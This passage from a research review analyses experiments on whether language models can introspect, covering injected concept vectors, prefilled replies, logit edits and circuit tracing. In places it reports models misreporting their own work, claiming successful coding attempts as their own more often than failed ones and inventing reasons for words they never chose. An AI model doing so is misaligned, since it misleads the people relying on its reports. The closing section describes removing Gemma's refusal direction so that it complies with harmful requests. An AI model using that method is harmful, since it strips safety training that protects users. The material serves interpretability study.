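Another, more basic reply to the experiment is that prompts also change activations. A model that has just read twenty sentences about sushi will have the concept active, so if it reports an injected thought about sushi, it may be right about its state and wrong only about how the state arose. People make this kind of mistake when they remember a joke they heard but think they made it up.

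Singh and colleagues accept this. They write that a genuine monitor could represent the content of its states without knowing their origin. A system could also get the origin right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. If an activation has length 10 and the researcher adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the new length is √125, or about 11.2, so a rule with a threshold of 11 would detect the injection.

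An experimenter could expose such a rule by lengthening activations in some other way, or by injecting a concept while keeping the length constant. The three-way test would not expose it, and Singh and colleagues say that even passing their test would not show that a model represents its own states. They conclude that success in the two-way test is not enough to establish introspection, but they do not claim that the models lack it.

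How much the confusion matters therefore depends on what the reports are meant to detect. These models often report tampering when nobody has altered their activations. But the same reports may be accurate if they are taken to mean that some concept is unusually active, and an injection can still be a clean way to test that.

A result from *Latent Introspection* also fits the weaker target. In one set of prompts, the researchers falsely told Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that they had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept, when they had actually injected a vector. With the document on introspection in the prompt, the model detected this "fine-tuning" with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent when the prompt truthfully described the injection. The model evidently had some information about the change, but it accepted whatever explanation the prompt gave. *Latent Introspection* leaves open whether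 the model could distinguish an injection from a manipulation of its input.

### Separating a thought from the text

In a related earlier experiment, Lindsey tested whether injecting a concept vector makes a model behave as if the word were on the page. It might, because concept vectors come from activations recorded while a model reads words. Lindsey showed the model an unrelated sentence and injected a concept such as bread over the sentence's tokens. In one run the model had to say what word it thought about while reading the sentence, and in another it had to copy the sentence out.

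Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of a sentence and a concept. A grader matched the model's word to one of ten candidates, so guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time. The model's copy of the sentence had to be exact. Every Claude model in the study gave both correct answers well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1, the best layer was again about two thirds of the way through. Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt also made the Opus models do much worse here.

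The result shows that the injection doesn't overwrite what the model reads, but not that the model can recognize an injected thought as injected. Each question specifies which kind of information to retrieve, and neither is about where a concept came from. If the sentence had been about a bakery, the model might have answered "bread" and copied the sentence correctly without any injection.

Lindsey finds the result fairly unsurprising and offers a simple explanation. The request to copy may activate attention heads that retrieve the words from early layers, while the request for a thought may activate others that retrieve more abstract information from later layers. An injection two thirds of the way through the model's layers would not change the early representations of the words.

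#### Asking about anything unusual

If a model can detect only that something is odd, it should do well when the experimenter asks about exactly that. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 42 percent of the time with an injection and 20 percent without one. The difference has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the injection could have made the model less confident in general, which would also move its rate of "yes" answers from 20 percent toward 50.

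Two replies seemed to reflect the concept. One mentioned "architectural spaces layered within my processing" under the "amphitheaters" vector, and the other mentioned "different textures of remembering" under "memories". The other replies didn't, but this is weak evidence that the model didn't know the concept, because the question didn't ask it to name one. Still, the question about oddness produced many false alarms, while the question about injected thoughts produced none. A sense of oddness that Opus 4.1 reports whenever asked therefore can't explain its success in the main experiment.

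Opus 4.1 also failed to report most random vectors, even very long ones, which supports the same conclusion. Lindsey suggests that the model may detect anomalies only along certain directions. If so, its detector is narrower than a general detector of either tampering or oddness.

### What trained detectors learn

A model trained to detect injections can succeed and still detect only a narrow kind. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report and name injected concepts. They injected each vector only at the prompt's last token, about two thirds of the way through the model. Half of the training examples about injection contained a concept vector. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest were split equally between examples with a random vector and examples with no injection, and the correct answer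 to both was that there was no injected thought.

The models were tested on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5 percent of injections, up from 7.9 percent before training, and named the concept in 71.2 percent of trials. It raised no false alarms. Not every model learned as well. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 percent.

#### Detection as a weighted sum

A detector of this kind needs very little machinery. Rivera and Africa work out the best possible test for a known vector $v$, assuming that natural activations follow a bell-shaped distribution. Let $\mu$ be the activation expected for the prompt, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix describing how activations naturally vary, and $h'$ the activation being tested. The test computes

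$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h' - \mu)$$

and reports an injection if $s$ is above some threshold. The score is a weighted sum of the differences between the actual and expected activation, with less weight on directions that vary a lot anyway. How well the test works depends on the ratio of signal to noise, which for an injection of strength $\alpha$ is

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

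If $v$ lies along one of the principal directions of natural variation, this is the length of the injection divided by the standard deviation of activations along that direction. Suppose the injection has length 4. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 4, and a threshold test with a 1 percent false alarm rate detects about 95 percent of injections. Along a direction with a standard deviation of 4, the ratio is 1, and the same test detects only 9 percent.

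To detect many concepts, a model needs only several such sums or one direction that many concept vectors share, not a general picture of its own states. Similarly, a shop's exit alarm detects tags rather than theft, so it misses a thief who has removed the tag and goes off when a cashier forgets to remove one from a customer's purchase.

#### The same length, other directions

Rivera and Africa tested whether the trained Gemma 2 9B responded to injections in general. They made vectors for the same concepts by other methods, scaled them to the same average length as the training vectors, and injected them.

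| How they made the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The interventions in every row altered the activations by about the same amount, so a tampering detector should have responded to all of them. But Gemma responded only to vectors that resembled those from training. Rivera and Africa conclude that it learned to recognize a set of directions rather than anomalies in general.

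The evidence against the model having a tampering detector is strong, but the evidence against an oddness detector is weaker. Activations vary a great deal along principal components, so a push along one of them is less unusual than a push of the same length along a typical direction. By the formula above, even an ideal test would often miss it. Random directions are a better example of oddness, but training explicitly taught the model to deny detecting random vectors.

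Measurements inside Gemma fit the idea of a learned signature. Rivera and Africa injected concept vectors at layer 28, where different vectors changed the activations in different ways. Over the following layers, the average similarity of these changes to a single shared direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. The researchers also predicted the final change from the concept vector. Adding this predicted change directly at layer 41 made the model as likely to report an injection as a normal injection did. Adding the concept vector itself at that layer did not.

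They also checked whether text could mislead the detector by injecting one concept while a system message named a different one as the topic. Gemma still answered correctly in 70 percent of trials, and when it was wrong, it failed to detect the injection rather than reporting the topic in the message. The trained model therefore distinguished text from injection better than the untrained models in Singh and colleagues' experiment. The comparison isn't direct, however, because these trials all included an injected vector and so didn't test whether text alone would set off the detector.

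#### Whether the skill extends further

If training had given the models a wider ability to monitor themselves, they might be able to use it for something besides answering the question. Singh and colleagues count uses such as hedging or control as stronger evidence of self-monitoring than accurate reports. Rivera and Africa steered models toward wrong answers to factual questions and found that the trained models gave those answers more often. Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 percent after training.

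This is weak evidence against self-monitoring. Strong steering often made the untrained models produce garbled replies, which count as resisting. The training also did general damage, cutting Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. A model could also detect the steering without being able to correct for it.

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman test transfer more directly in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained one version of Gemma 3 27B only to detect injections and another to name the concepts as well. They varied the wording of the questions and the required answers, so the model sometimes had to reply "east" for an injection and "west" for none. A simple push toward "yes" would not produce the right answer to such a question.

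On new concepts, both trained versions of Gemma detected every injection and raised no false alarms. Before training, Gemma reported an injection in 37.2 percent of trials with one and 75.4 percent of trials without one. The version trained to name concepts did so correctly in 84.6 percent of injection trials.

Thompson and colleagues also address the possibility that models simply notice activations of abnormal size. Lindsey's injections worked best at strengths 2 and 4, but the trained Gemma succeeded at strength 1, with the vector added only while the model read the prompt. A trained model therefore doesn't need activations of extreme size, though they may still have helped the untrained models.

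The version trained only on detection had perfect detection but named only 2.6 percent of the injected concepts, up from none before training. A detector that reacts to a direction shared across injections would behave this way, because that direction need not carry information about which concept the researcher injected.

Neither kind of training significantly changed the model's control over its own activations. Thompson and colleagues measured this control by asking the model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a concept, then comparing how strongly the concept was active in each case.

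They then asked the model about properties of the injected concept and told it not to name the concept. The version trained on naming was asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, and it answered "Popes" for popes and "living" for the other five concepts, including concrete and spears. When the injected concept was "champions" and the model was asked for its opposite, it answered "champions". Each test used only six concepts, and training a model to reply with the concept's name could easily make it do so even when the question requires another answer. The results show that the model's answers were inflexible, but not that it lacked the information.

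To help show what these trained models learned, researchers could give them Singh and colleagues' sentences about sushi without injecting a vector. A model that had learned to detect oddness in general should report an injection, while one that had learned a signature should do so only if the sentences happened to produce the same pattern. They could, because researchers make concept vectors from activations that text produced.

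## Prefilled words and edited output probabilities

Researchers can also prefill part of a model's reply or edit its logits, without adding anything to its activations. Both methods avoid the side effects of a badly made vector, but they come too late to change any planning that led up to the prefilled word or the word chosen from the edited logits.

### What a prefill leaves behind

A model keeps no record of who chose a word. Its activations at position $t$ depend only on the tokens up to that position:

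$$h_t = f(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The formula has no term for whether the model sampled the token $x_t$ or an experimenter supplied it. If the model writes "bread" in one run, and an experimenter supplies "bread" after the same text in another, the cached keys and values are identical, so nothing inside the model distinguishes the two runs.

The model can still judge how well the word fits. Just before the word appeared, it computed a probability $p$ for that word, and the activations behind this prediction are still in the cache. Suppose an experimenter supplies the word in half of all trials, drawing it at random from a list of 1,000 words. For a word on the list,

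$$P(\text{prefilled} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + p}$$

The chance that someone prefilled the word is 0.3 percent if the model had given it a probability of 0.3, and 91 percent if the model had given it 0.0001. Even a perfect judge would therefore mistake a prefilled word for the model's own if the model might well have written it. It would also mistake the model's own word for a prefilled one on the rare occasions when the software sampled an unlikely word. These mistakes are not failures of introspection, because the model has no further information that could correct them.

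Models register when a token fits the preceding text poorly. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) appended single tokens to fixed texts and measured how uncertain Llama 3.1 70B then was about the next token. A token's surprise is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.3 has 1.7 bits of surprise and one with a probability of 0.0001 has 13.3. The more a token's surprise exceeded the amount expected from the model's uncertainty beforehand, the more uncertain the model became. Steering the model along directions that track surprise also changed its uncertainty, so the internal surprise signal affects the output.

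A model may register that a word doesn't fit and still not report tampering. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers swapped a word in the output of 19 models. Surprise and uncertainty rose afterwards in every model, but the share of replies that explicitly flagged something odd ranged from 1 to 46 percent. Almost no reply said that someone had substituted a word, and some attributed the odd word to a typo or the model's own playful choice.

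### Did the model mean to say it?

Lindsey used prefills to test whether models consult their earlier plans. The experimenter showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the experimenter asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically called the word an accident. That is correct, but a model could give this answer just by noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence.

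Lindsey then repeated the exchange but added the bread vector over the words of the sentence, before the prefilled reply. The transcript up to the question was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often. When it accepted the word, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and added three controls:

- Injecting a randomly chosen other concept over the sentence tests whether any disturbance makes the model accept the word. The effect depended on the injected concept matching the word.
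- Injecting the matching concept after the prefill, over the experimenter's question, tests whether an active thought of bread is enough. This did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence under the same injection tests whether the vector has overwritten the text.

The scoring is somewhat biased towards finding an effect. In one reply, Opus 4.1 claimed that it had meant to say "bread", then called its own explanation bizarre and retracted the claim. Lindsey counted replies like this as acceptances. To compare models, Lindsey also used each model's largest effect across all layers and strengths, which inflates the figures. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones.

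#### Remembering a plan or reading again

Lindsey distinguishes two ways a model could answer the question. It could look back at the prediction it made before the word appeared, which Lindsey calls its intention, or it could ignore that prediction and work out from the text what it would probably have said. There are intermediate possibilities, since the model could look back at any stage of its earlier processing.

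The experiment rules out the explanation that the model works only from the words, because the words did not change. But if the model rereads the sentence, it does so through the cache, and the injection altered the cache at exactly the sentence's positions. The altered cache may have made the sentence seem to be about bread. "Bread" would then be a reasonable response, and the model could accept the word without consulting any plan.

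The controls do not exclude the possibility that the injection makes the sentence seem to be about bread. A vector added over the question leaves the stored sentence unchanged, so it would not have this effect. The model's ability to copy the sentence does not rule it out either. Lindsey's own explanation is that copying may draw on early layers, which a later injection does not change, while the sense of what the sentence is about is represented in later layers.

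Another difficulty is that the injection's effect depends on the layer. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting about two thirds of the way through had no such effect, although it worked best for getting the model to name the concept when asked what word it was thinking of. If the model checked the prefilled word against what it had been about to say, we would expect the injection that most changes what it says to be the most convincing. Lindsey takes the difference as a sign that separate mechanisms handle the two tasks. It could also mean that the check uses an earlier, rougher impression of the sentence instead of a finished plan.

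An experimenter could separate intention from apparent context by keeping the injection but asking about the context instead of the model, for example, "Would most people think of bread when they read this sentence?" If the injection increased yes answers to this question as much as it increased acceptance of the word, the apparent context would explain the result. The experimenter could also leave the sentence untouched and inject the vector only at the last token before the reply, where the model makes its prediction.

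#### Swapping the cached request

Asvin G. and Lindsey instead replaced part of the cache with states from another prompt. They wrote eight pairs of requests, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis", each followed by a request to explain why the topic is interesting. They told Llama 3.1 70B to answer and then to report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. After the model finished answering, they overwrote the cached keys and values of one request with those of the other request in the pair.

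The swap changed the model's verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the cached request for haggis, it reported a prefill that had not happened. They produced such false reports in all eight pairs, for at least one starting point of the swap. When they prefilled an answer after the open request, such as "Haggis is", the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across the five topics they tested. Swapping in the matching request cut that probability to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

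The swap works even after the answer is finished, so the model cannot have settled the verdict while the answer was being written. The surprise signal does not explain the swap's effect either. When the researchers restored only the part of the effect that lay along their surprise and uncertainty directions, the verdict did not change. Restoring only the remaining part reproduced the swap's whole effect on the verdict.

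Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored in the request's cached states. But the swap also changes what the user seems to have asked. Anyone who saw a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about pizza would suspect a mistake, even without knowing what the writer had planned. A better pair would be two requests that leave the choice of food open but lead the model to choose different foods. Swapping their states would change the plan, but the answer would suit both requests equally well.

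### How models recognise prefills

If a model can judge a prefilled word only by how well it fits the context, its success should depend on what makes the prefill stand out. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

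Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where the researchers put them. It never disowned unaltered text. The low detection rate is partly due to the question the model was asked, since with the most helpful prompting it recognised 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning. However, Wang and colleagues also found that warning models about prefills in advance produced more false alarms.

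The researchers separately measured whether a model went back to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Across models and conditions, resistance had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model recognised the insertion. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 said that the text was not its own but still went along with it in 28 percent of trials. In another 12 percent, it returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion. A model's denial that it meant something is therefore a poor guide to what it does next, and vice versa.

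Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to recognise it but had no consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. In longer transcripts of programming work, some models were more likely to claim they had written successful attempts than failed ones. Opus 4.5 also mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned the text.

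All these cues are in the text, so another reader could use them too. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that one model can take over another's conversation history and continue as if the history were its own. A useful control is therefore to give the same transcript to a different model and ask whether the assistant meant what it said. If both models do equally well, the first has shown no privileged access.

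Language models sometimes accept a choice they never made as their own. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has attributed the wrong choice to you. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a test of fifteen language models in which the experimenter calmly misstated the model's earlier choice. Removing the model's reasoning from the first turn, but leaving its choice, significantly increased acceptance of the false choice in four models. In DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. The four models seem to have relied on rereading their reasoning to notice the error. Six others noticed it almost every time, with or without the reasoning.

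The wording of the question also matters. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* that the same open models responded differently to Lindsey's question about intention than to a question about tampering.

### Prefills as experimental tools

A prefill can also help when the question is about something else, because it lets the experimenter fix one part of a reply and study the rest.

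#### Forced identification

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, begin Gemma 3 27B's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish it. The forced identification rate is the share of injection trials in which the model then names the right concept. The prefill supplies the "yes" regardless of how the vector affects the model's willingness to say it, so even a model that is reluctant to claim inner states has to name something.

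In one comparison, Gemma detected 39.5 percent of injections when it answered freely, but named the concept in 57.7 percent of trials with the prefill. So in at least 18 percent of trials, it could name a concept whose injection it would not have reported. When Macar and colleagues switched off internal features involved in detection, the detection rate fell to 10.1 percent, while the naming rate with the prefill fell only to 46.2 percent. Naming the concept evidently depends much less on those features than detection does.

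Prefilling "The thought is about" stops a push toward "yes" from affecting the result, but it also makes it easy for a vector that simply makes the model say "bread" to produce the right answer. Forced identification rose toward the later injection layers, while detection peaked in the middle ones, as one would expect if a late vector acts almost directly on the choice of word. A high identification rate shows that information about the concept reaches the output, but not that the model recognised the concept as one of its own thoughts.

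The model may also treat the prefilled claim as text it didn't write, since the claim contradicts the denial the model would usually give. Some models might retract the claim instead of completing it, as they did with prefilled preferences. Counting retractions separately from wrong guesses would show how often this happens.

#### Priming with the concept word

Lindsey's standard prompt has the model reply "Ok" to the explanation of injected thoughts. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with the name of a concept, so that the model appeared to have answered "Bread." for no reason. They then ran the trial with and without injecting that concept.

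Neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever claimed to detect an injection when there was none, so an out-of-place word in the model's own turn was not enough to produce a report. Zou and colleagues found something similar with odd words in the prompt. They replaced one of ten candidate words with a concept word or a random one, injected nothing, and asked the models which position had been altered. The models picked the replaced word in 0.9 to 11.1 percent of trials, while guessing would give about 10 percent.

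At every layer, the concept word helped the models name the injected concept more than it helped them detect the injection. The table shows the layers where each rate rose most.

| Model and measure | Layer | Reply "Ok" | Reply with the concept word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, detection | 75 | 22.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen, correct identification | 35 | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama, detection | 40 | 28.7% | 36.5% |
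| Llama, correct identification | 40 | 8.1% | 17.4% |

At layer 40 in Llama, the odds of a correct identification rose by a factor of 2.4 and the odds of detection by a factor of 1.4, so the difference does not come from comparing percentages with different starting points.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection and identification use separable mechanisms. The result supports this, but the extra identifications are not evidence of introspection, because the answer was now in the transcript. A model that noticed something odd and needed a guess could use the strange word it had apparently just said. Priming with one word and injecting another would test this directly. If the priming word were "bread" and the vector were for oceans, a model that answered "bread" would be taking its guess from the transcript.

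### Editing the logits

A logit edit leaves less behind than a prefill, since it affects later positions only through the token that the software picks. Suppose the model gives "bread" a probability of 0.0001, and an experimenter adds 9.2 to its logit. This multiplies the odds by about 9,900 and raises the probability to roughly one half. In about half of the runs, the model's reply contains "bread", and the cache is exactly what it would be after a prefill. In the rest, the reply contains some other word, and the edit leaves no trace. A logit edit therefore amounts to a prefill that happens with a certain probability, and a model's failure to notice one is not a failure of introspection, because introspection could not have detected it.

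Editing a model's output probabilities has limited use as a test of introspection, even when the model is asked to report those probabilities. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) asks models what probability they assigned to the token that actually came next, and how uncertain their prediction was. A model could in principle answer from its cached activations, since those activations determined the prediction. But if an experimenter edits the logits afterwards, the edit changes the probability the software uses and leaves the activations as they were. A model with perfect access to its own states would then report the original probability and appear to be wrong. To change both, the experimenter has to alter the activations before the model computes its logits.

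An edit made as the model answers sets the report directly, without changing its supposed cause. Any explanation the model then gives starts from a word that its own processing did not favour, as in forced identification.

### Reports of sampling temperature

Sampling temperature is also a manipulation of the output probabilities, and researchers have asked models to report it. The software divides every logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before it picks a token:

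$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely words appear more often.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model, to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love "hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". They count these answers as introspection in a minimal sense, because the temperature affected the sentence and the model reasoned from the sentence to a correct report.

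Changing the temperature fits the definition of a clean intervention well, because it changes exactly what the model's report is about and affects the report only through that change. But the effect passes through text that anyone can read, so the reports fail Lindsey's internality criterion. A clean intervention can therefore show that a report depends on its target without showing that the model looked inward. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* compares this to a person learning that they have a fever by reading a thermometer that someone else used on them while they slept.

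Song and colleagues, who make that comparison, also showed how easily a model's own sentence can mislead it about its temperature. They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or one with neither label, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then to judge whether the temperature was low or high. At every temperature, the models nearly always answered "low" after a factual sentence and "high" after a crazy one. The reports followed the style of the sentence, which the prompt can change as well as the temperature.

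Temperature can also affect the answer even if the model does not reflect on the sentence, because the software samples the answer at the same temperature as the sentence. Suppose a model always favours "low" over "high" by 2 logits, whatever it has written. It will say "high" in 1.8 percent of trials at a temperature of 0.5 and in 21 percent at 1.5. It would report "high" more often as the true temperature rose, even though it had judged nothing. Experimenters can remove this effect by sampling the sentence at the temperature under test and the answer at 0. When Song and colleagues had models judge finished sentences at temperature 0, the judgements were no better than chance.

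### Using a deliberate bias toward "yes"

A logit edit can test the control questions that researchers use to look for a general push toward "yes", although it can't test introspection. Researchers can add a known amount to the logit for "yes", with no injection, and check whether the control questions reveal the push.

Suppose injections raise the rate of "yes" answers to the detection question from 1.8 to 20 percent. Adding 2.6 to the logit for "yes" would be enough to cause this increase. The experimenter makes the same addition on each control question and counts the "yes" answers. If a question still never gets a "yes", then its lack of "yes" answers under injection is no evidence against a shift of that size, and the experimenter should drop the question or compare logits instead.

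Deliberately pushing a model toward "yes" also helps to interpret methods that make models report injections more often. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they left permanently on in Gemma. On 100 concepts absent from its training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without adding false positives. A constant push toward "yes" can have the same effect, so this result doesn't prove that the vector did anything more. If "yes" is 1 logit behind "no" when there is an injection and 8 behind when there is none, adding 3 to "yes" in every trial raises detection from 27 to 88 percent and false positives from 0.03 to 0.7 percent. At that rate, 100 control trials would have about an even chance of producing no false positives.

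The experimenter could settle this by finding the plain logit edit that gives the same false positive rate as the trained vector. If that edit also gave the same detection rate, the vector would merely have made the model more likely to report a difference that it already registered. Macar and colleagues think that the vector mainly amplifies an existing ability and lowers the threshold for reporting. But the vector must have done more than favour "yes", because it also raised forced identification by 21.9 points in trials where the prefill had already supplied the "yes".

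## Tracing the route from injection to report

No control guarantees that an injection is clean, so some researchers accept an imperfect injection and trace how it reaches the report. Suppose injecting a vector for "bread" leads a model to say "yes". Blocking the general push toward "yes" will stop the reports if the vector's whole effect passes through that push, but not if the effect passes through something that registers the change.

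### How a mediation test works

A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect, and mediation analysis measures how much of the effect passes through it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used this method to find which neurons and attention heads in language models mediate the effect of changing gender in the text on bias in the output.

For an injection, the test has five steps:

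1. Run the prompt without the vector and record the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run the same prompt with the vector. The difference between the two reports is the total effect.
3. Pick a possible mediator, such as the output of one layer.
4. To block the mediator, repeat the injected run but overwrite the mediator with its value from the clean run, then let the later layers compute as usual. If the report disappears, the effect depends on that mediator.
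5. To transplant the mediator, repeat the clean run but give the mediator its value from the injected run. If the report appears, the change in the mediator is enough to produce it.

Researchers usually call this copying between runs "activation patching", though *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also lists the names "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention".

Blocking and transplanting can give different answers. In the earlier worked example, an injection changed both a state S and a tendency B to say yes, and raised the probability of "yes" from 1.8 to 50 percent. Patching S or B alone gives the two cells that the original experiment could not observe:

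| Path | Fall in "yes" when blocked | Rise in "yes" when transplanted |
|---|---|---|
| Through S | 23.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Through B | 45.3 points | 25.1 points |
| Sum | 68.4 points | 28.0 points |

The total effect is 48.2 points, which matches neither sum, because S changes the probability more when B is high. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that under the definitions in the 2020 paper, the parts are guaranteed to add up to the total only in a linear model. Blocking can also miss a mediator altogether, because if either of two components can carry the effect alone, blocking just one changes nothing.

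A patch is also an intervention, so it can go wrong in the same ways as an injection. For instance, it may combine activations that never occur together. Even a clean patch shows only which activations carry the effect, not what they represent.

### The circuit in Gemma 3 27B

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used these tests to trace how an injection leads Gemma 3 27B to say "yes". Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, at strength 4, and examined the later layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes each token position separately.

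Blocking whole attention layers one at a time had little effect. Blocking the MLP in layer 45 lowered detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent, the largest drop for any component. That MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when transplanted into clean runs.

Macar and colleagues then split the MLPs into features, using a separately trained approximation called a transcoder. They picked the 200 features that most strongly promoted "no" and called them gates. The top-ranked gate is in layer 45. Injections turn these gates down, which removes the default denial.

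Evidence carriers are the features that turn the gates down. They are most common in layer 38, right after the injection, and each becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in some direction. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", and others respond to interjections and changes of topic.

Two stages are needed because the gates respond to injections in opposite directions. A single feature can rise or fall as the activation moves along a line, but it can't peak in the middle. Let $x$ be the size of the injection along one direction. With invented numbers, two carriers and a gate could work like this:

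$$c_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad c_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad g = \max(0,\; 5 - c_1 - c_2)$$

The gate $g$ is 5 when there is no injection and falls to 2 when $x$ is either 3 or −3.

The table gives the results of blocking and transplanting each group of features.

| | Gates | Evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Features patched | up to 200 | up to 441,000 |
| Detection, before and after blocking | 39.5% → 10.1% | 38.6% → 13.8% |
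| Highest detection after transplanting | 25.1% | about 10.5% |
| Forced identification, before and after blocking | 57.7% → 46.2% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Macar and colleagues also blocked all the carriers for the top-ranked gate, which roughly doubled the gate's activation in injected runs. Blocking features only weakly connected to the gate made little difference. This is good evidence that the carriers suppress the gate.

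The evidence that the gates are specific to detecting injections is weaker. Since Macar and colleagues selected features that promote "no", turning them back up would probably lower the rate of "yes" answers to many questions. An experimenter could test this by copying the gates' values from an injected run into a run that asks whether the Earth is flat. If the model became just as inclined to say "yes", the gates would affect yes-or-no answers in general.

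#### A separate route for naming the concept

As the prefill experiment showed, naming the concept depends much less on the gates than detection does. Naming depends more on the carriers, and blocking them reduces it by a third. The two abilities therefore seem to share some early processing and separate later.

Detection also uses some information about the content. When the injected concept was bread, both food features and features unrelated to food helped suppress the top-ranked gate. A model can therefore use the content of a thought to detect it without being able to name it.

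### How training creates the gate

Macar and colleagues also looked for the circuit in Gemma before assistant training, when the model claims to detect injections whether or not there are any. They found no layer whose MLP or attention output made a meaningful difference when patched, and the top-ranked gate responded much less to injections. They conclude that the circuit develops during later training. The patching result is partly expected, because a model that can't distinguish trials with an injection from those without one has no successful detection to trace. The gate comparison is also imperfect, because it used a transcoder trained on the assistant version for both versions.

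In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, detection appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. After the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, it claimed an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After DPO, the false positive rate was close to zero and the detection rate was 9.8 points higher.

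Macar and colleagues repeated this step with 5,000 pairs from OLMo's general training data:

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the better reply chosen at random | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with better and worse replies swapped | −21.8 |

The training's effect seems to depend on the comparison between replies. Leaving out any one subject area, such as mathematics or safety, preserved a clear advantage for injected trials. Macar and colleagues did not establish why the training has this effect. It may teach the model to deny strange claims firmly, and the injection may then interfere with the denial.

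Supervised training can still teach a model to report injections if the examples are about injections, as in the sentence-finding experiment by Hahami and colleagues. OLMo's ordinary training examples contained no such reports for it to imitate.

### Removing the refusal direction

Assistant training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests and to deny having inner states. To test whether refusal suppresses detection, Macar and colleagues took the difference between Gemma's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at each layer. They then removed the component of the model's activations along that direction. As reported earlier, this raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent.

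Removing the refusal direction is a second intervention, so it needs its own controls. Macar and colleagues set its strength by how readily Gemma complied with harmful requests while staying coherent, not by how much detection improved. In a simpler version of the experiment on five models, removing a random direction by the same amount mostly did not improve detection, so the effect doesn't come from disrupting the model in general.

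These controls don't rule out that the model simply became more willing to say "yes", which could produce the same numbers. Adding 2.7 to the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" would raise detection from 10.8 to about 64 percent and, if the original false positive rate was 0.5 percent, raise false positives to 7.3 percent. An original rate of 0.5 percent would produce no false positives in 100 control trials more than half the time. This calculation is rough because concepts differ in how often the model detects them.

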